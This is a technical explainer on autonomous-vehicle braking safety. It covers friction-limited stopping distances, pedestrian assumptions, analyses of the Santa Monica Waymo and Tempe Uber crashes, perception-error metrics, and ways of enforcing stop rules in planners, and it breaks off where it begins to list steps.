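On a level road, friction limits a car's deceleration to roughly $\mu g$, where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road and $g$ is 9.81 m/s². With illustrative values of $\mu$, the maximum is about 6.9 m/s² on dry asphalt ($\mu = 0.7$) and 3.9 m/s² on a wet surface ($\mu = 0.4$).

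A slope adds to or subtracts from this. For a gradient $s$, positive uphill and negative downhill, a good approximation for a car braking at the limit is

$$d = v\rho + \frac{v^2}{2g(\mu + s)}.$$

At 35 mph on the wet surface, the car needs 38.8 metres to stop on the level, 32.6 metres going up a 10% gradient and 49.1 metres going down one. On a dry road, the slope matters less in ordinary braking because the car can brake harder and still achieve its planned deceleration of 4 m/s².

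A wrong assumption about friction is dangerous because the car detects the error only after it starts to brake. If the planner assumes the car can brake at 7 m/s² and begins to respond 25.2 metres from a stopped vehicle, but the road allows only 4 m/s², the car will hit that vehicle at about 23 mph.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow different parameters for wet roads, ice and snow, so the car must determine which set applies. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* treats this as a question of whether the road's friction falls within the range the system has selected. It finds that variation and uncertainty in road conditions make it hard to stay safe while still allowing acceptable driving. A system that always planned for ice would be safe on ice but far too slow on dry days. A practical compromise is to use a cautious friction value whenever the road may be wet and to slow down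 until the car has better evidence of grip.

### IEEE 2846 and reasonably foreseeable behaviour

IEEE published standard 2846 in April 2022 to make these assumptions more consistent. It covers "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which it defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". For a set of common situations, such as following a vehicle or approaching a person on a crossing, the standard lists the properties of other road users that a safety model must put limits on. RSS is one model that could use this list.

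Developers who follow the standard must assume a maximum braking rate for a vehicle ahead. For a pedestrian on or near a crossing, their assumptions must include a maximum speed, a limit on heading and a response time. The overview expresses these limits as symbols, so developers still have to choose the values. IEEE recommended practice 3321 (2024) gives guidance on how to select and validate them.

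The published evidence supports a wide range of assumed pedestrian speeds. IEEE's review of research on how people move found average crossing speeds of 1.5 to 1.9 m/s in several studies, a maximum of 4.0 m/s for joggers in a laboratory and 4.6 m/s for a pedestrian crossing illegally. The highest running speed in the review, 12.4 m/s, is about the top speed of a world-class sprinter. A car could hardly move if it allowed for someone that fast behind every parked van, but allowing only for average walkers would leave it unprepared for a running child.

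According to the IEEE working group's page, *WG*, the 2846 standard does not cover perception and prediction errors or guarantee the safety of the overall system.

### Choosing a speed near hidden areas

Parked vehicles, bends and hill crests all shorten the distance at which the car can see a hazard. No improvement in object recognition will reveal a child who is completely hidden from the sensors, so the car has to adjust its speed. Solving the stopping-distance formula for speed gives the fastest the car can go and still stop within a visible distance $d$:

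$$v_{\max} = -a\rho + \sqrt{a^2\rho^2 + 2ad}$$

| Visible distance | Maximum speed, braking at 4 m/s² | Maximum speed, braking at 7 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 10 mph | 12 mph |
| 10 m | 16 mph | 20 mph |
| 20 m | 24 mph | 30 mph |
| 40 m | 36 mph | 46 mph |

These figures, again with a response time of 0.5 seconds, suit a stationary object beyond a bend or crest. Someone who runs out between parked cars is harder to allow for, because she may appear at any gap, including one that is only a few metres ahead. Let $t$ be the time she takes to get from where the sensors first see her to the car's path. The front of the car can strike her only if it is too close to stop and too far away to have passed. To rule this out, the distance the car covers in time $t$ must be at least its stopping distance, which gives

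$$v \le 2a(t - \rho).$$

If the car passes 2.4 metres from the gap and a child runs at 3 m/s, $t$ is 0.8 seconds. With braking of 7 m/s², the limit is 4.2 m/s, or about 9 mph. If the clearance is 1.5 metres or less, no speed above zero satisfies the condition. Where the road is wide enough, moving further from the parked cars can therefore help as much as slowing down. Even then, the child could run into the side of the car.

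RSS avoids such low speeds by limiting what the vehicle must allow for from people it cannot see. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a child behind a parked car, where the vehicle can assume that the child will not suddenly enter its path. Once the child becomes visible, the vehicle must respond, taking evasive action if it can do so without causing another crash. If the assumption proves wrong and the vehicle has no room left, it may still have behaved properly under RSS even though it hit the child.

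The defence of this assumption is that preparing for the worst at every hidden spot would make normal driving impossible. This is reasonable for a main road lined with parked cars, but much weaker outside a school at drop-off time, where children running into the road are foreseeable. The model lets the limits it assumes for hidden road users depend on the map and other features of the scene. Designers could therefore require the car to expect faster and more sudden crossings near schools, which would make it slow down there.

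### The Santa Monica crash

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo vehicle struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The main official account is the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

The Waymo car had dropped off a passenger in front of the school, turned left at a stop sign and headed north with nobody on board. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went round to its front and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph on a dry road. It braked but struck her near its front-right headlight. She came from the car's left, so she had almost cleared its front. She had minor injuries and did not need to go to hospital.

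Waymo said its system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, according to Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. Neither account gives the braking rate. As an illustration, assume 7 m/s². Slowing from 17 to 6 mph then takes

$$\frac{7.6^2 - 2.7^2}{2 \times 7} = 3.6 \text{ m},$$

and stopping completely would have taken another 0.5 metres. With the same 3.6 metres of braking, a car that started at just under 16 mph would have stopped in time. So about half a metre more, or about 1 mph less at the start, would have avoided contact.

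Waymo also said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human "in this same situation" would have made contact at about 14 mph. At the same assumed braking rate, the human would have started to brake only 0.3 seconds later than the Waymo vehicle. That difference is plausible, and the lower impact speed matters. William Riggs, an academic at the University of San Francisco, said in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that the collision would have been much more severe if the car had been going faster.

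But Waymo's comparison puts the human driver in the same situation, presumably also at 17 mph. A careful driver who saw a line of cars letting children out might have been going slower. Continuing the illustration, if the Waymo vehicle took 0.5 seconds to respond, the human in the model took about 0.8 seconds. At 12 mph, that human would have stopped about a metre short of the girl. Even if the model is right about reaction times, it doesn't establish whether the car should have been going 17 mph.

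The crash happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. Newton, in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, argues that the car was probably exceeding 15 mph just before it left the slower zone. The published figures do not show whether it was, though the car's speed log would. Allowing for the assumed response and braking distances, the car could have left that zone at 15 mph and reached 17 mph by accelerating at about 1.3 m/s², which is ordinary for a car that has recently pulled away from a stop sign. Newton also reports that investigators found no evidence of speeding, but the NTSB's preliminary account does not include that finding.

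On 28 January 2026, NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26001 to investigate whether the car exercised appropriate caution given the nearby school, the time of day and the children present (*ODI Resume*, 2026). The investigation covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation system. NHTSA is also examining the vehicles' intended behaviour around school zones, whether they keep to posted speed limits, and Waymo's response after the impact.

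Both investigations remain open, according to the published record. In its preliminary account of 3 March 2026, the NTSB said that it was still investigating all aspects of the crash and had not yet determined the probable cause. NHTSA has asked Waymo how it identifies school zones and their speed limits, and how its vehicles detect children and groups of children. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes those questions but not the company's answers.

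## Tracing how perception errors delay or prevent braking

The stopping distances above count from when the vehicle detects a hazard, but the car brakes only if its prediction system also places the hazard in its path and its planner acts on that forecast. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before hitting her, but did not plan to slow down for her until 0.2 seconds before impact.

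### Six kinds of perception error

Suppose a pedestrian is crossing the road ahead at 1.4 metres per second. The car's perception system can make five kinds of error about her, and it can also report a pedestrian who isn't there.

| Error | What prediction does | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | Makes no forecast for her | Treats the space she occupies as free and keeps its speed |
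| Seen late | Makes a sound forecast, but later | Brakes harder, or too late |
| Wrong class | Expects her to move like something else, such as a cyclist riding along the lane | Plans around a path she will not take |
| Wrong place | Starts her path from the wrong point | Brakes too early, too late or not at all |
| Lost and found again | Starts afresh without knowing her speed | Abandons the stop, then resumes it with less room |
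| Invented | Forecasts a path for nobody | Brakes for nothing |

When perception misplaces an object, the direction of the error matters. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) distinguishes errors that make an object seem too near, which tend to make the car stop safely in front of it, from errors that make it seem too far away, which can lead to a collision. If a car travelling at 35 mph plans to brake at 4 m/s² and places a pedestrian 5 metres too far away, it will reach her at about 14 mph unless a later measurement corrects the error and it brakes harder. With crossing traffic, making an object seem too near can also be dangerous. If an approaching car seems closer to the junction than it is, the self-driving vehicle may pull out in front of it because it expects the car to clear the junction sooner than it will.

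The sideways error from a misaligned sensor grows with distance. If the sensor points 5 degrees off, a pedestrian 40 metres ahead appears 3.5 metres to the side of her true position. That is about the width of a lane, and enough to make a pedestrian in the road appear to be on the pavement.

When the system loses an object and finds it again, the delay lasts longer than the missing frames because the system has to estimate the object's speed again. Suppose each position measurement is typically off by 10 centimetres. A speed calculated from two positions a tenth of a second apart is then typically off by 1.4 metres per second, which is as fast as the pedestrian is walking. If the positions are a full second apart, the error shrinks to 0.14 metres per second. Radar measures speed directly, but only towards or away from the sensor, so it helps little with someone walking across the road. Without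 her earlier positions, the system can hardly tell whether she is crossing or standing still.

### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a dry, street-lit road in Tempe, outside any crosswalk. The SUV had approached at about 44 mph with an operator in the driver's seat. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted it with an ADS that was still in development. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the system recorded.

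| Seconds before impact | Speed | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Several switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and moving along the left lane |
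| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Other | Standing still, partly in the SUV's path |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path |

The system tracked her until the crash but never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, it treated her as a new object, ignored her earlier positions and predicted her path using a default for the new label. The default was generally that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and that an "other" object would stay where it was. So for nearly four seconds, the system predicted that she would either stay still or move along the next lane, while she was walking towards the SUV's path.

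When a label lasted a little longer, as at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the system could use some tracking history. It still predicted that the object would travel along the lane, presumably because a few tenths of a second of history was too little to outweigh the default.

Even the correct label might not have been enough, because the software did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could forecast a crossing from their measured speed, but only while the "pedestrian" label stayed the same. Uber's vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators reported occasionally encountering people crossing mid-block. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated.

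### Uber's braking rules

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the woman to the right. By 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and the system detected an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require braking above 7 m/s² or jerk (the rate at which braking changes) above 5 m/s³.

The software then delayed braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the system could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. Uber added the delay because it feared false alarms would trigger extreme manoeuvres. The car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

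After the delay, Uber's rules let the software brake hard only if that would prevent the collision; otherwise, it could only slow the car gradually. By then hard braking could not prevent the crash, so 0.2 seconds before impact the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

A rough calculation shows how much each rule affected the impact speed. The SUV was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the system recognised the emergency. If it had braked at 7 m/s² immediately, it would have hit her at about 17 mph instead of 39 mph. But under the 5 m/s³ limit, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach that rate. With that limit in place, removing the delay and allowing the car to brake for an unavoidable crash would have lowered the impact speed only to about 35 mph. Under the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber adopted later, the same changes would have lowered it to about 23 mph.

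The SUV lost more time to the poor forecasts than to the delay. To stop within Uber's own braking limits, it had to start braking about 42 metres from the pedestrian, 2.2 seconds before impact. It had detected her 3.4 seconds before that point, and a correct forecast at any time in between would have allowed it to stop without emergency braking.

### The disabled factory brakes and the operator

The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but it was inactive whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands.

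Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of the simulations, this slowed the SUV enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph. Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got a similar result on a closed course, where a standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

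The operator was the remaining safeguard, but she was streaming a video on her phone throughout the trip and looked down from about 6 seconds to 1 second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond in time. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had gone from two operators per car to one in autumn 2017, and the NTSB found that the company had no effective measures against the inattention that tends to develop when people supervise automation.

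### Separating the perception error from the design choices

In Tempe, the perception system gave the woman a series of wrong and changing labels. The developer had designed the system to erase an object's tracking history whenever its label changed, and to assume that unknown objects stay still. It had also chosen to delay and limit braking, and to disable the car's factory emergency braking system. Any developer should expect wrong labels from a system in development, and these choices left the car with little protection against them.

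By the time it resumed road tests in December 2018, Uber had changed most of this. Its software kept an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It braked without the one-second delay, even when braking could only soften the impact. Uber also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, and put a second person back in the car. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, so this is weak evidence about false alarms at 45 mph.

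Uber also replayed the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said the new version would have correctly classified the woman 88 metres away and started braking more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether keeping the history would have been enough on its own, because the new version also labelled her correctly and included other updates. Engineers could test this by feeding the original wrong labels into the new prediction software.

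### How confirmation rules cost time

Many perception systems filter out brief false detections by reporting an object only after detecting it in several frames in a row. This delays the report, and one missed frame restarts the count.

Let $p$ be the probability that the detector finds the pedestrian in any one frame, and $E_k$ the average number of frames it takes to find her $k$ times in a row. To reach $k$, the detector must first reach $k-1$ and then succeed once more. If that frame fails, it has to start again. This gives

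$$E_k = \frac{E_{k-1}+1}{p}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad E_3 = \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{p^2}+\frac{1}{p^3}.$$

Suppose a car brakes for a pedestrian only after detecting her in three consecutive frames, and each frame has an independent probability $p$ of detecting her. This takes 3.7 frames on average when $p = 0.9$, and 9.1 when $p = 0.6$, perhaps because it is dark or she is partly hidden. At ten frames a second, the difference is about 0.54 seconds, and a car at 35 mph travels 8.4 metres in that time. If the car had just enough room to stop at 4 m/s² after the shorter delay, it would reach her at about 18 mph after the longer one.

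A more forgiving rule requires three detections in any five frames. At $p = 0.6$ it confirms 68% of pedestrians within the first half second, compared with 39% for three in a row. But if a false detection appears at a given spot in 5% of frames, the chance of confirming it within five frames also rises, from 0.04% to 0.12%. How much of this risk to accept depends on how the car responds to weak evidence, since it could begin braking gently before confirmation.

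### Errors that persist from frame to frame

These calculations treat misses in successive frames as independent. In practice, a pedestrian in dark clothing or half behind a post looks much the same a tenth of a second later, so a detector that misses her once will probably miss her again.

Suppose the detector finds her with probability 0.9 after a frame in which it detected her, but only 0.15 after a miss. Over time it still finds her in 60% of frames. The average wait for three detections in a row falls slightly, from 9.1 frames to 7.6, because detections now cluster together. Misses also cluster, so the chance of missing her in all of the first ten frames, a full second, rises from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 11.

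Much longer misses occur in recorded data. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) ran detectors on two public collections of labelled driving data, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. BEVFusion, a detector that combines lidar and cameras, failed to match a vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds. At ten frames a second, that is about 160 consecutive frames, a run that would almost never occur if misses were independent from frame to frame. In another recording, AB3DMOT, a lidar-based tracker, tracked a non-existent object about 20 metres ahead for 19 seconds.

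A confirmation rule therefore helps less than a calculation that assumes independent errors suggests. It delays the response to real pedestrians, yet a false detection that lasts 19 seconds still passes it. Waiting for more frames from the same detector adds little if each frame repeats the same mistake. Persistent errors also affect testing, because 10,000 frames of 100 pedestrians are closer to 100 separate trials than to 10,000. Developers should count how many pedestrians the detector missed for too long, as well as how many frames it got wrong.

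### Injecting errors into a planner

To learn what such errors do to driving, researchers can corrupt the information that a simulated planner receives. A perception error model does this without simulating cameras or lidar. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) writes it as

$$\mathrm{PEM}(W) = W + \varepsilon,$$

where $W$ is the true surroundings and $\varepsilon$ the error. The paper concentrates on random jumps, measurement noise and bias within fixed limits.

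*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) reviews how these models developed. Early studies bypassed a simulator's sensors and gave the vehicle an altered list of objects. Some later models start from the real objects in the scene, so they can remove or misplace an object but may be unable to add one that isn't there. Others learn from recorded data how errors persist over time, so they come closer to reproducing the long misses that Kaul and colleagues found.

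In their own experiment, Nascimento and colleagues simulated a vehicle crossing a one-way street without traffic lights. It had to choose a gap between five cars that had the right of way and travelled at up to 54 km/h. They ran 8,695 simulations with correct information and 9,661 that each had one of six errors: a missed car, an invented car, a blind region, an angle shift, a distance error, or a delay of about 0.29 or 0.58 seconds.

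All of the errors significantly raised the odds of a collision except the distance error, whose effect was not statistically significant. The distance error did significantly reduce the gap to the nearest vehicle. It could make cars seem either closer or further away, so its results average over two different mistakes.

The researchers set the size and frequency of the errors themselves instead of measuring them on a real detector. Their smallest angular shift was 5 degrees, which moves an object's perceived position by about a lane's width at 40 metres. Errors were either "permanent", lasting the whole run, or "intermittent", depending on a new random draw every 14.5 milliseconds. Even at the highest setting, a 50% chance per draw, an intermittent error lasted only 29 milliseconds on average. Many real errors last longer than that but end before the drive does. The experiment tested decisions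 about when to pull out in front of cars, so its results may not apply to braking for a pedestrian.

### Scoring detectors by their effect on driving

Developers usually compare detectors by average precision, which combines how many real objects a detector finds with how many of its reports are correct. As Kaul and colleagues point out, missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers such scores as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course.

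*EPSM* (2025) gives an example in which the detector misses one car approaching from the left on a collision course. The standard F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays fairly high, between 0.76 and 0.93, but the paper's own safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04 over 28 frames as the car gets closer. The researchers chose this example to demonstrate their metric.

Philion, Kar and Fidler proposed a more direct test in 2020. They ran a planner on the detector's list of objects and again on the correct list, and scored the detector by how far the two plans differed. Missing a parked car barely affects the score if the car would not have changed the plan. Other researchers judge the danger from geometry, without running a planner. For example, *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses the RSS definitions to decide which missed objects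 matter, and also accounts for detection time.

Kaul and colleagues convert each error into braking. For an invented object at distance $R$ that the car is approaching at closing speed $\Delta v$, with response time $\rho$, the braking needed to avoid it is

$$a = \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2(R - \Delta v\,\rho)}.$$

A car closing at 8 metres per second on a false object 25 metres ahead, with a response time of 0.3 seconds, would brake at 1.4 m/s². Multiplying the average braking by the time the error lasts gives the speed the car would lose for no reason. For a missed object, the researchers instead record the hardest braking that avoiding it would have required at any moment. They then add up the results for every error. These are their totals for cars in the nuScenes data, where a track is one object followed over time:

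| System | Tracks of missed cars | Total peak braking needed (m/s²) | Tracks of invented cars | Total needless speed loss (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 3,252 | 7,550 | 36,239 | 60,242 |
| CenterPoint | 3,554 | 8,247 | 40,172 | 39,955 |
| BEVFusion | 3,865 | 9,766 | 3,440 | 4,723 |

BEVFusion would cause by far the least needless braking, but it has the worst totals for missed cars. Error counts alone can be misleading, because AB3DMOT reports fewer nonexistent cars than CenterPoint, but those it reports persist longer and would slow the vehicle more.

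This result doesn't show that BEVFusion is the most dangerous of the three, because the researchers used the same confidence cutoff for every system. The systems assign confidence differently, so another cutoff could change the ranking. The collision check also ignores lanes. About 90% of the missed cars it rated critical were outside the vehicle's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to find cases worth a closer look, not to certify safety.

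Some evidence also supports the standard scores. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) let detectors drive a simulated car and compared how well it drove with the detectors' scores. A planner-based measure had correlations of 0.78 with overall driving performance and 0.77 with the number of collisions. Measures based on average precision did better, and the nuScenes score, which extends average precision, predicted driving better than average precision alone. The study advises against relying on planner-based measures alone, but it used only one planner and a simple driving score.

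That finding is compatible with the *EPSM* example. A vehicle whose detector finds more objects will usually drive better, so average precision is useful for choosing between detectors. It is much less useful for deciding whether a detector is safe enough, because that depends on rare misses that barely affect the average. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) tries to connect detection scores to safety. It uses a score based on whether the reported box covers the side of the object that faces the vehicle, and tests that score against collision rates in simulated driving.

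Most of these scores rate boxes around objects, so they do not cover signals such as a school bus's flashing red lights.

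## Enforcing the stop inside the planner

A car with perfect perception can still drive past a school bus with flashing red lights if its planner gives other goals more weight. Engineers can put the stopping rule in five places, and each leaves the planner a different amount of freedom to break it.

| Where the rule sits | What it does at an active school bus | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Soft cost | Adds points to any path that passes the bus | Enough delay can outweigh the points |
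| Strict ranking | Compares progress only among the paths that obey the rule best | A slight doubt about the signals can hold the car indefinitely |
| Constraint in the optimisation | Limits the search to paths that stay behind the bus | There may be no such path |
| Check on candidate paths | Deletes the paths that pass the bus | It may delete every candidate |
| Safety filter on the chosen action | Brakes if the action would carry the car past the bus | It corrects one action at a time and cannot plan a better route |

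A vehicle can combine several of these. Except where the text says otherwise, the examples below assume that perception is right.

### Soft costs and strict rankings

Suppose a car with a hypothetical planner has stopped for a school bus. The planner's penalty for delay starts at zero and grows by 2 points a second, and its penalty for passing a bus with active signals is 50 points.

For the first 25 seconds, the car waits because the delay penalty is smaller than the penalty of 50 for passing the bus. After that, the delay penalty is larger, and even with every component working as intended, the car drives past the bus while its lights are still flashing and a child may be crossing.

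The car waits less time when the system is less sure that the signals are active. At 60% confidence, the expected penalty for passing is $0.6 \times 50 = 30$ points, and the car leaves after 15 seconds. In general, if the signals are active with probability $p$, the passing penalty is $C$ and the delay penalty is $r$ points a second, the car leaves after $pC/r$ seconds.

| Penalty for passing | 100% sure | 60% sure | 10% sure |
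|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 25 s | 15 s | 2.5 s |
| 500 points | 250 s | 150 s | 25 s |

Making the penalty for passing a stopped school bus ten times larger would keep the car waiting through most stops, but a fall in the car's confidence that it must stop can cancel the gain. Designers could instead cap the delay penalty at 40 points, below the 50-point penalty for passing. The car would then wait for as long as it was certain it had to. At 60% confidence, however, the expected penalty for passing would be only 30 points, and the car would still leave after 15 seconds.

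The result also depends on how the planner counts time. A planner that counts only future time would compare the 50 points with the penalty for the remaining wait. If it predicted that the bus would stay another 30 seconds, it would pass at once, because the penalty for waiting would be 60 points.

Under a strict ranking, the car never goes while the signals are active. The planner first finds the lowest possible violation of the top rule, $V_1$, and then improves the next goal, $V_2$, without giving any of that up:

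$$V_1^* = \min_x V_1(x), \qquad \text{then} \quad \min_x V_2(x) \ \text{ subject to } \ V_1(x) = V_1^*.$$

If $V_1$ measures passing an active bus and $V_2$ measures delay, waiting scores zero on $V_1$ and the length of the wait doesn't matter. Rulebooks apply the same principle.

The ranked planner also waits at 60% confidence, because any chance of a violation is worse than none. But it would wait at 1% too, so a parked bus with a reflection on its lamps could hold up the car for as long as the reflection lasted. Designers therefore need a separate threshold for when a signal counts as active. The ranking is strict above that threshold, but choosing the threshold brings back some of the weighing that the ranking was meant to remove.

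### When no path satisfies every constraint

If $s_k$ is the position of the front bumper at step $k$, the hard constraint for a red light is $s_k \le s_{line}$ at every step.

Sometimes no trajectory satisfies such a constraint. Suppose a school bus 25 metres ahead switches on its red lights when the car is travelling at 35 mph, and the planner may brake at no more than 4 m/s². The car needs more than 30 metres to stop, even if the brakes respond instantly. The problem is therefore infeasible, and the optimiser returns no trajectory even though the car urgently needs one.

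In this case the braking limit caused the problem. The 4 m/s² limit is largely for comfort, and at 7 m/s² on a dry road the car would stop in 17.4 metres. Engineers can design the planner to relax its comfort limits before the requirement to stop. If the car cannot stop in time even at the limit of its tyres, it needs a prepared fallback, such as braking as hard as the road allows.

Another common solution is a slack variable, $\varepsilon$, which lets the planner exceed the limit at a price:

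$$s_k \le s_{line} + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \ge 0, \qquad \text{with } w\varepsilon \text{ added to the cost.}$$

The optimisation problem now always has a solution, but the constraint has become a soft cost with weight $w$. It works as a hard constraint only while $w$ is high enough.

Take a car travelling at 10 m/s (22 mph), 12 metres from the stop line. If it brakes at a constant rate $a$, it stops after $50/a$ metres. Let discomfort cost $a^2$ points and let each metre past the line cost $w$ points. When the car overshoots, the total is

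$$J(a) = a^2 + w\left(\frac{50}{a} - 12\right),$$

which is lowest at $a = \sqrt[3]{25w}$. To stop at the line, the car has to brake at 4.2 m/s², and the optimiser chooses that rate only if $w$ is at least 2.9. With $w = 1$ it brakes at 2.9 m/s² and stops 5.1 metres past the line, although it could have stopped in time.

A weight of 3 solves that case. If the same car starts braking only 8 metres from the line, it needs 6.25 m/s² to stop in time. That is still possible on a dry road, but the optimiser will brake that hard only if $w$ is at least 9.8. With a weight of 3, the car brakes at 4.2 m/s² and stops 3.9 metres past the line. A weight can therefore look like a constraint in the code and pass all the ordinary tests, yet fail on approaches that need hard braking.

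Some planners penalise the square of the slack because it suits their optimisers. The penalty for the first few centimetres past the line is then almost zero, so the car always overshoots a little if stopping exactly at the line is less comfortable. In the 12-metre example, a car with a penalty of $3\varepsilon^2$ stops about 0.4 metres past the line.

Engineers can avoid this by solving the problem in two stages. The optimiser first finds the smallest slack that is physically possible, which is zero whenever the car can stop. It then holds the slack at that value while improving comfort and progress. This again ranks stopping strictly above comfort and progress, but it requires an extra calculation in each planning cycle. The software should also record every use of slack as a violation, so that engineers know how often the car crosses the line.

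### Checking candidate paths

Some planners generate many candidate trajectories and choose the best. A checker can test each candidate against the stopping rule and delete those that break it. Engineers can inspect this test more easily than a set of weights, and it works no matter how the planner produced the candidates.

*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) uses two verifiers to check each plan. One tests whether the planned trajectory obeys traffic rules and whether the vehicle can physically follow it. The other tests whether the plan's fail-safe trajectory avoids every place that other road users could occupy under worst-case assumptions. If a plan fails or the situation becomes too risky, fallback layers can use the fail-safe trajectory.

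A checker can choose only among the trajectories it receives. If a planner generates 200 ways of passing the bus and no way of waiting behind it, the checker will reject all 200. Designers should therefore ensure that the planner always includes at least one trajectory that stops.

The length of the trajectories also matters. Suppose a checker looks 1.5 seconds ahead and the stop line at a red light is 24 metres away. A car holding its speed at 35 mph covers 23.4 metres in that time, so its trajectory ends just before the line and passes the check. But the car already needs 30.4 metres to stop when braking at 4 m/s². To prevent this, the check has to include the distance the car will need to stop.

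### Control barrier functions

A safety filter can do this with a control barrier function. This is a function $h(x)$ of the vehicle's state that is positive when the vehicle has room to spare, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For every state in the safe region, the vehicle must have some available control $u$ that satisfies

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\gamma\, h(x),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. (The general form replaces $\gamma h$ with any suitable increasing function of $h$.) The vehicle may use up its spare room, but it must do so more slowly as less remains. If $h$ starts at or above zero and the condition always holds, $h$ never becomes negative.

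For a stop line, the obvious choice is the distance $d$ to the line. It doesn't work on its own, because $d$ shrinks at the car's current speed whatever the brakes do at that instant. A better choice is the distance left over after a full stop at braking rate $b$:

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

With $u$ as the car's acceleration, negative when it brakes, $h$ changes at the rate $\dot h = -v - vu/b$. Putting this into the condition gives the highest acceleration that the filter may allow a moving car:

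$$u \le b\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v} - 1\right).$$

The limits below are for a car travelling at 35 mph, with $b$ = 4 m/s² and $\gamma$ = 1 per second.

| Distance to the line | Spare distance $h$ | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 29.6 m | +3.6 m/s² |
| 46 m | 15.6 m | 0 |
| 40 m | 9.6 m | −1.5 m/s² |
| 35 m | 4.6 m | −2.8 m/s² |
| 30.4 m | 0 | −4.0 m/s² |

The filter passes on the planner's requested acceleration or the limit, whichever is lower. At 40 metres from the line, it brakes the car at 1.5 m/s² if the planner requests a constant speed, but leaves a request to brake at 3 m/s² unchanged. A smaller $\gamma$ makes the filter intervene earlier. At 0.5 per second, it starts slowing a car travelling at 35 mph about 62 metres from the line instead of 46.

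This version assumes that the brakes act instantly, so a real filter must also subtract the distance the vehicle covers during the response time. This version also uses the measured distance to the line as is, while others add a margin for measurement error.

The guarantee holds only if the car has enough room to stop at the start. If the lights on the school bus come on 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 35 mph, $h$ is already −5.4 metres. The condition then requires braking of at least 5.4 m/s², which a wet road may not allow. Barriers can also conflict, for example if one requires the car to brake for a red light and another requires it to keep its distance from a truck close behind. Engineers may add slack to resolve this, but they then face the same problem with weights as in the optimiser.

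### Keeping a verified stop in reserve

A stop line is fixed, but other road users move, so a place that is safe to stop in now may not be safe in three seconds. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff argue that developers can't verify every traffic situation in advance, and propose that the vehicle verify each planned trajectory as it drives.

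The method always keeps a safe stop in reserve. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains it as a proof by induction. The steps are roughly as follows:

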